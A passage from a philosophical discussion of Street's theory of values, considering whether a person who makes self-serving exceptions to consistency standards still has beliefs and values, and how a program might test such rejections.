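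Finally, the person should be able to reject the consistency standard itself. Guardo describes Shannon, who usually believes whatever her other beliefs make very likely, but makes an exception for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed. Guardo argues that Shannon is extremely peculiar but still really has beliefs. Similarly, someone might accept transitivity in general but make an exception for choices she would bitterly regret, and it would be hard to deny that she still had values.

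However, if she could reject any standard whenever she disliked the result, no procedure could show her that she had made a mistake, and Street's theory is supposed to allow for mistakes. Street would also say that someone who rejects the rule about necessary means no longer judges that she has conclusive reason to reach the end. And people sometimes reject a rule because they have misunderstood it. A program could show the person what she would lose in a particular case by rejecting the rule, and accept the rejection only if she still maintains it. The designer would still have to decide how to explain the loss and how many times to ask.
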